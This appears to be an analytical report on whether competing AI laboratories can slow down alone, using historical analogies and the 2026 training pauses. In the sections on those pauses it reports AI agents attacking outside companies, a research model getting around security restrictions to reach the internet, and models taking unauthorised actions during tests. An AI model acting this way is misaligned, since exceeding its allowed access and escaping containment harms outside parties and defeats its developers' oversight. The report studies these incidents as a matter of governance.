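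Drug companies, too, can profit without being first. After Squibb patented the first of a new class of blood-pressure drugs in 1977, at least 11 similar drugs followed. Entering early was still an advantage, since the first two companies in the class had 90% of its US sales in 1990.

Competition may have affected spending even though budgets stayed steady. Companies that expect rivals from the start may choose a high level of spending and stick to it, and a company that has fallen too far behind may not bother to respond. Cockburn and Henderson also studied only drug discovery, not later testing on patients, where companies may behave differently. Still, their finding counts against the idea that companies automatically match a rival's every move, the way many volunteers in the staged race seemed to.

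If a company slows down alone, rivals that learn from its work will have less to learn from, and may slow a little too. AI companies do copy one another, as the rapid spread of reasoning models showed. But the 2% figure suggests that the effect was small, at least in drug research.

### Followers and leaders in disk drives

Makers of computer disk drives competed more openly, because anyone could compare how much data their products stored. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that the leader was less likely than the firms behind it to bring out a better drive, and when it did, the improvement was smaller and took longer. The pattern was weaker where many firms were entering the market or where firms made drives for their own computers, two cases in which rivalry should matter less.

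A follower has more to gain from a better product than the leader does, because it can win customers from every firm ahead of it, while some of the leader's new sales would replace its existing ones. Igami (2013) estimated that established disk-drive makers' reluctance to undercut their own products explained at least 51% of their delay in adopting new technology relative to new firms. Followers may also have had an easier task, because catching up with a known design is simpler than inventing the next one.

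*Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether AI companies behave like disk-drive makers. If they do, the leaders will stay close together, and none will have much time to spare for safety. According to a reply, a company very far behind may give up, leaving the leader under less pressure. AI leaders probably have less reason than disk-drive makers to hold back a better product, because a company that sells subscriptions can add a new model to the same subscription without losing the sale. If the disk-drive pattern holds at all, the companies keenest to innovate would carry on if the leader alone paused.

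### The inverted U

Across industries, competition may speed up innovation only to a point. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, followed 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how low an industry's profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell.

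In the main estimate, innovation peaked where margins were about 5% of sales. By the same formula, an industry with margins of 10% would produce 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with margins of 2% would produce 20% fewer.

In one economic theory, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the rivals are. Companies that are level innovate to escape competition, because a small advance lets them earn more than their rivals. Fierce competition discourages companies that lag behind, because they would earn little profit even if they caught up. Since the leading American AI companies are only months apart, this theory suggests that competition is speeding them up.

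The curve is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. Innovation itself changes profit margins, so it is hard to tell whether competition is affecting innovation or the reverse. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, European trade reforms and rulings against monopolies, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, and the curve kept its shape. When they measured innovation by research spending, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. In 2013 the economist Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose.

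Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) point out in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that "competition" can also mean different things. With Richard Blundell, they had earlier found more innovation in competitive industries, but within each industry the companies with the largest market shares innovated most. Profit margins are a particularly poor guide to competition in AI, where companies lose money partly because they are spending heavily on future models. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the curve whether having one company fewer would slow AI down.

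### The recombinant DNA moratorium

None of these competitors tried to stop together, but biologists did in July 1974. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria that carried genes from tumour viruses, or that had become resistant to more antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory.

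Any laboratory with the right materials could have ignored the request, and nobody inspected them. But the field was small, and a scientist who ignored the moratorium could gain credit only by publishing the result, which would have revealed the breach. Many scientists also depended on government grants. No breach came to light. After about seven months, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded.

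Commercial rivalry soon strained those rules. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The moratorium had come before there was an industry to resist it. Genentech, which won the race to make human insulin in bacteria, was not founded until 1976.

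### Missiles and nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union could each see much less of what the other was doing. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting. As late as June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four.

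Better information showed that the United States was ahead, which removed one reason for racing. But military planning and domestic politics also drove the Minuteman programme, and the country still deployed 1,000 of the missiles by 1967. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could count. Both then put more warheads on each missile, which the freeze allowed.

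The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had earlier paused nuclear testing without a treaty. They stopped in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing on September 1, 1961, with almost no warning, and the United States followed two weeks later. Other countries could easily detect a large explosion, but not the preparations for one. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect.

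### Biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons included almost no way to detect cheating. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly inside an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

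The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. A country can keep a promise that its rival is breaking if falling behind would do it little harm.

| Case | Who could defect | What others could see | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|
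| Recombinant DNA | Any equipped laboratory | Published results | About 7 months, then safety rules |
| Missile build-up | Two superpowers | Launchers, once satellites could photograph them | None until the freeze of 1972 |
| Nuclear testing | Three countries, plus France outside the pause | Explosions, but not preparations | 34 months |
| Biological weapons | Any government with laboratories | Very little | Never in the Soviet Union; since 1969 in the United States |

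### How AI compares

Few companies can build frontier AI, which should make a pause easier to organise than one among the world's molecular biologists. But the companies have far more to lose than Berg's colleagues, who risked only delay and lost credit. Unlike the United States with biological weapons, they also can't regard falling behind as harmless.

Satellites can count large data centres, as they can missile launchers, but outsiders can't easily see how capable the models inside are, just as they can't easily see how many warheads each missile carries. A limit on data centres alone could therefore push companies to get more from each chip, much as the launcher freeze left room for more warheads. A company that obeyed a ban on releases could still prepare its next model in private, as the Soviet Union prepared its tests.

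AI would also change a lot in the time these agreements took. The biologists needed 23 months to get from Berg's letter to the NIH's rules. If the trend Epoch measured in September 2026 held for that long, the best AI models would gain about 27 points on Epoch's index, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

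## How rivals' moves have changed release dates and safety rules

In Cockburn and Henderson's study, drug companies kept to their research budgets regardless of what their rivals spent. AI companies have reacted to one another more visibly. On several occasions since 2022, a company has launched a model sooner, tested it for less time or loosened a safety rule after a rival's move. The evidence that the rival's move caused the change ranges from a chief executive's announcement to launch dates that are merely close together.

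| Date | Rival's move | What followed | Evidence that rivalry was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Google sped up its reviews and launched Bard | Press reports of an internal presentation |
| May 2024 | Google was about to hold its developer conference | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week | Unnamed sources |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | OpenAI promised earlier releases | Altman said so |
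| April 2025 (date of report) | Several rivals were launching models | OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months | Unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | Google released Gemini 3 | OpenAI moved staff to ChatGPT and released GPT-5.2 | Altman's memo for the move; OpenAI denied it for the date |
| February 2026 | Rivals were advancing quickly | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Anthropic said so |
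| September to November 2026 | The leading companies launched new models | More launches followed within weeks | Timing only |

### Launches brought forward

Of all the cases, Google's response to OpenAI's ChatGPT provides the best evidence that a company changed its review process after a rival's launch. Google had similar technology but had been slow to release it. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, Google's managers had declared a "code red", The New York Times reported. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned a fast-track "Green Lane" for ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public on March 21. Bloomberg then reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled colleagues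 who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch.

A week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, Altman wrote on X that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. But it is hard to identify a release that moved. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on January 31, in line with Altman's estimate of about two weeks on January 17, before R1 appeared. Alibaba released a model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and Reuters took the unusual date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek.

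Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and about two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed other projects, such as advertising and a personal assistant, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which relayed The Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the alert would force the company to focus and promised new releases "fairly soon", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week.

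The code red may even have slowed OpenAI's most ambitious work. The Journal suggested the company might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. Moving researchers onto a chatbot may give customers more frequent improvements but slow research on the next generation of models.

The evidence that rivals' launches changed release dates is weakest for the autumn of 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all launched models within weeks of one another, but together they were launching about 31 a year. At that rate, even if launch dates were random, a rival would launch in the week after a company's own launch about a third of the time. A company also cannot build a frontier model in a week, so it could respond that quickly only by bringing forward one that was nearly ready.

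### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests into one week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the testing team confirmed that the schedule was tight but said a week had been enough, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event.

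In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain some of the cut, but automated tests are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

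Anthropic faced similar pressure in February 2025 but delayed a release for more safety testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when senior safety staff warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

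Amodei called the delay of a few days "painful" because of the competition. Much of this account comes from him, but it shows that a company can resist pressure to skip a test, at least when the delay is short. Anthropic also had a written policy that specified what staff should test for and required stronger safeguards if the model crossed a set threshold.

### Rules that depend on rivals

An AI company's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have frameworks that explicitly take rivals' behaviour into account.

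OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safety requirements for a type of risk if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it was published, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The Decoder noted that the clause came shortly after the reports of shorter testing.

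Under another provision, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This provision attracted less attention and has none of the conditions above.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, similarly takes rivals' conduct into account. If comparable models with few safeguards are already public, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk of misuse. Google may also accept the same level of security for a model's weights that other companies use for similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause would require OpenAI to do better than the rival.

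The reasoning behind these provisions makes sense for a single release. A criminal who can already get dangerous help from one company's model gains little from a second model offering the same help. But if every company reasons this way, each can relax its safeguards because the others have, and the total risk grows even though no single decision seems to add much. OpenAI's condition reduces this danger, because if two companies each had to stay stricter than the other, neither could drop its safeguards below the other's. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule.

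The reasoning also works less well for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional uncontrolled system adds its own danger, however many others exist. Google's rules partly reflect this. For models that could automate AI research, its release rules do not count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk, but its security rules still allow comparison with other companies.

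| Company | What rivals' behaviour can change | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How strong its safeguards must be | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | How much added risk of misuse it accepts, and how well it protects model weights | It may match the security of similar models |
| Anthropic | Whether it must delay a highly capable model | It must be clearly ahead, or all its relevant rivals must have strong safety measures |

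In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model under the existing framework.

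### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that promise with more flexible commitments. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

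Anthropic loosened its rule because of what it expected rivals to do, not in response to a particular launch. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The old rule was already less absolute than it sounded, since a footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic consider weakening its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without them.

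In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the claim that Anthropic had given in to competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many close observers believed the company had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much.

Anthropic's new policy can require it to be more careful when its rivals are behind or are careful themselves. If Anthropic builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor finds a better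 safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but might not delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation in which race models predict the most danger. The promise to wait when ahead might apply only briefly, because leads among the American companies are so short. Anthropic keeps some commitments whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against the misuse of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

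Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. One test is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to meeting the second test, though the cause of the speed-up is uncertain.

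A revision in July made the second test harder to meet by requiring that progress speed up overall. The test is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, even a large one. Two revisions in April had strengthened the policy slightly. One made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought appropriate. The other let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2.

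### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also tighten safety rules, and his evidence comes mainly from recruitment. Anthropic has tried to hire thousands of people, and many joined because of a particular safety practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect, though less often, with customers and the press.

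He gives no figures and names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other employers a false idea of what recruits value.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that companies copy good practices. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one. According to GovAI, the frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But METR had introduced the idea, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise such frameworks. So rivalry over staff and customers was only one of several reasons they spread.

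In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI announced its own first phase, with four outside organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but the White House Accord had called for similar steps between the two announcements.

Companies seem to copy each other's documents and inspections more readily than each other's delays. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August, after OpenAI had begun to slow work on Astra, that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, but by then the heads of several companies had publicly called for a slower pace.

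In October, Amodei defended his strategy by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, whose own list of Anthropic's choices included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the withdrawal of its promise to pause. Amodei called the deals and the spending ordinary business and said the company had needed more flexibility in its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the sacrifices were real but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

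Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by staying at the frontier. How strong that objection is depends partly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind. Amodei thinks a company that is behind can still move its rivals towards safer practices, but with less influence. Yet when Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market.

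## The pauses and delays of 2026 and what they cost

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but by the end of the year both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their training without waiting for a rival to join them.

| Company and period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products |
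| OpenAI, from August, no end date given | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and some hacking tests on unreleased models | Other training |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools | Work on less capable models |
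| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models, until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of existing models, internal use |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Research with older models |

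### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's slowdown began as an emergency measure after its agents attacked outside companies in July. The company stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By July 30, Altman was saying the attack had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

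A second reason followed on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the unreleased Astra. OpenAI slowed both the model's development and its release. Anthropic had slowed only a release in February 2025, when it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a few days because of what the model could do. So OpenAI was not the first leading laboratory to slow down for this reason, although *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that it might be.

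OpenAI was also following its written safety framework, which required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could have changed this rule first, as Anthropic had done in February, but it followed the rule for at least a few weeks despite the competition.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and monitor more of its models' work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. Many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says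 it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products continued. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra. Research had continued in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and researchers shifted most of the computing power freed by the slowdown to other work. But many small experiments cannot replace one very large run, and OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

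### Anthropic's summer pause

While OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to. But on September 1 it disclosed that it had also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks and tools a model practises with). It also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and briefly suspended its own. Most of the training had resumed by September, but some environments still awaited a manual review or better monitoring.

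The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and pretraining researchers worked on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these transfers started in April, so they cannot have been only a response to the July incidents.

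Anthropic's two statements are compatible. In August it said its models' growing abilities did not require a pause, and in September it described a temporary stop to repair the environments where it trained and tested them. But anyone who heard only the first would probably have thought Anthropic was training at full speed.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model got around security restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI responded with a broader pause than the one in August. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and doing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

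The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI lost more than 11 days' work, because it also abandoned training the model involved and planned to start again with changes to improve its alignment. Stopping evaluations also reduces safety, since a company needs them to find out what is wrong with a model.

### Anthropic's November measures

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The earlier pauses followed incidents, but he said this one came before Anthropic had any credible sign of a security problem, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A model that begins pretraining in January still needs later training and testing, so customers are unlikely to notice the delay until well into 2027.

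The 14-day waiting period applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". If it trained one every three months, the rule would be in force about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model during the wait. The rule would matter more if new models came more often or improved more on their predecessors. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

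Anthropic will not offer new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This hold has no end date and could last longer than the training delay. It does not slow research, and internal models may move further ahead of public ones.

Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. That left open a much longer pause, but Anthropic would decide when to begin one.

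### Limited releases and other developers

By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some new models to selected partners first, Axios reported. Google did the same in October with Gemini 4 Carbon. This lets a company fix problems before millions of people use the model, and may give outside security teams time to prepare. It also earns some revenue and shows customers what the company can do. A company therefore loses less by limiting a release than by withholding the model completely, and it delays public access without delaying the development of the capability. Government-ordered withdrawals are a separate matter because they don't show what a company would choose to do.

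The documented training pauses all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed a hack by its own AI. Employees of both Meta and Google DeepMind signed the petition for a slower pace. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers may have stopped training runs for safety reasons without disclosing it. Anthropic's summer pause became public only after most of the work had resumed. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights cannot limit those models to selected users.

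### What the pauses cost

One direct cost was the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack, which experts estimated was worth $4 million to $15 million, Forlini reported. That is very little for a company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around a trillion dollars.

The new monitoring requires extra computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of chips, this would leave about a sixth less computing power for the models themselves. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival that skipped such checks could get more research out of the same chips every day, which could eventually matter more than a two-week pause.

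On November 30, OpenAI also acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and said that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it while arguing for common rules, and the case for those rules is stronger if laboratories that act alone fall far behind. Altman had predicted a drawback in September and thought it worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

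OpenAI's public rankings show little sign of lasting damage. Astra took the record on Epoch's index after the first pause. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each topped an index after the second pause, but OpenAI had roughly caught up with Anthropic about a week after Fable 5.2 appeared.

The companies had been overtaking one another before the pauses, so these changes cannot be used to measure the pauses' effect. At Epoch's trend rate, even a complete halt for the 25 days of the two pauses would have set OpenAI back by only about one point, whereas Astra beat its predecessor by eight points. A company can therefore lose a few weeks and still take the lead with its next model.

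OpenAI also had strong demand after the August pause. Siddiqui reported that so many people wanted Astra that the company turned away new subscribers to its $200 plan. That is only its most expensive consumer plan, and some business customers may still have left because of the July attack or the delay. The effect on revenue is harder to judge. Amodei has said in general terms that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but he did not say how much the 2026 pauses cost.

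AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, but Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced its delay. These reactions are weak evidence, but investors may have feared that an industry-wide slowdown would reduce spending on chips and data centres, while thinking a six-week delay was too short to hurt one company.

Anthropic's measures were only five days old on December 5. When it announced them, it was selling a model tied for the top score on Epoch's index, so it had little to lose at first from withholding a better one. It will lose more if rivals release stronger models while it keeps its own internal.

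### Other explanations for the pauses

A company short of computing power could present a forced delay as caution. That explanation does not fit OpenAI's August pause well. The shortage that led OpenAI to turn away subscribers came after Astra's launch, and the earlier pause saved little computing power, because researchers used most of what it freed for other work and the new monitoring required more. Anthropic's delay is harder to judge, because putting off a large pretraining run frees chips for customers whatever the reason for the delay.

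The companies' plans to sell shares have also raised suspicion. On June 4, Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, days after it had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted the timing. A reputation for caution might reassure investors, particularly after the summer's incidents. But a company about to sell shares also wants to show fast growth, which a pause puts at risk.

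Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The timing is poor evidence of the company's motive. Anthropic no longer needed the announcement to help sell the shares, but it may have waited until the sale was over to give investors bad news.

Reputation probably played a part. Nolan described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers switched to a more capable model. According to Axios, OpenAI said its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the July attack. Its first emergency measures, however, clearly were. A pause made partly for reputation is still a pause, but the company may have less reason to continue it once public attention moves on.

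The evidence of pressure from staff is better. Several senior safety and ethics staff, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI when it announced the August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem behind the July attack seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

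In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Days later Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On November 24, six days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

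The order of events does not prove that employees caused the pauses, since the same incidents and test results could have alarmed both staff and executives. But it does show that competition for researchers can give companies a reason to slow down. Companies usually fear that falling behind will lose them staff, but in 2026 they also had reason to fear that staff would leave if development did not slow.

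Safety risks still best explain the details of OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong or did not meet its security standards, let other work continue, and set safety conditions for resuming. Staff pressure and reputation may help explain why it acted quickly and told the public. The safety explanation for Anthropic's November delay depends more on Amodei's word, because no public incident prompted the delay.

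### Slowing alone

These cases show that a company will sometimes slow down even if its rivals don't. In August OpenAI stopped some of its most important training while Anthropic was publicly saying that it did not need to pause. According to ABC News, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In November Anthropic postponed a training run, although OpenAI's newest model was about level with its own and no agreement required either company to wait.

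None of the completed pauses shows that a company can sustain a long one. One of OpenAI's lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, much less than the few months by which one American company can lead another. Competitors also had little time to take advantage of them. OpenAI gave the length of its August pause only when it described the pause in the past tense, and the September pause was about half over when the news came out. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test because rivals learned of it in advance, but it is also short enough for a company to recover from.

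The difference in length may also explain why Anthropic could postpone training in November after withdrawing its pause pledge in February. That pledge could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, however far ahead its rivals got. The delay has a planned end, and Anthropic can decide then whether to extend it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause. In her view, pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. If verification takes months, a company may have to choose between its safety standard and its place at the frontier. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks that keeping humans in charge will require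 more than a temporary pause by one company.

Anthropic's hold on releases could become a harder test because it has no fixed end. If a rival launches a clearly better model before Anthropic's filters are ready, Anthropic will have to either lose customers or lower its standard.

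## Agreements among companies and the law on collusion

Anthropic would lose fewer customers by holding back new releases if its rivals did the same. But before companies can rely on one another, they need to agree on what to limit, where to set the limit, how to check compliance, and what happens if someone cheats. The missile freeze of 1972 covered all four. The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers, set a number for each side, counted them by satellite, and could each start building again if the other cheated.

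In the best-known call for an AI pause, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory in 2023 to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. The paper responds to a June essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic added that a credible pause must also specify what ends it and who settles disputes.

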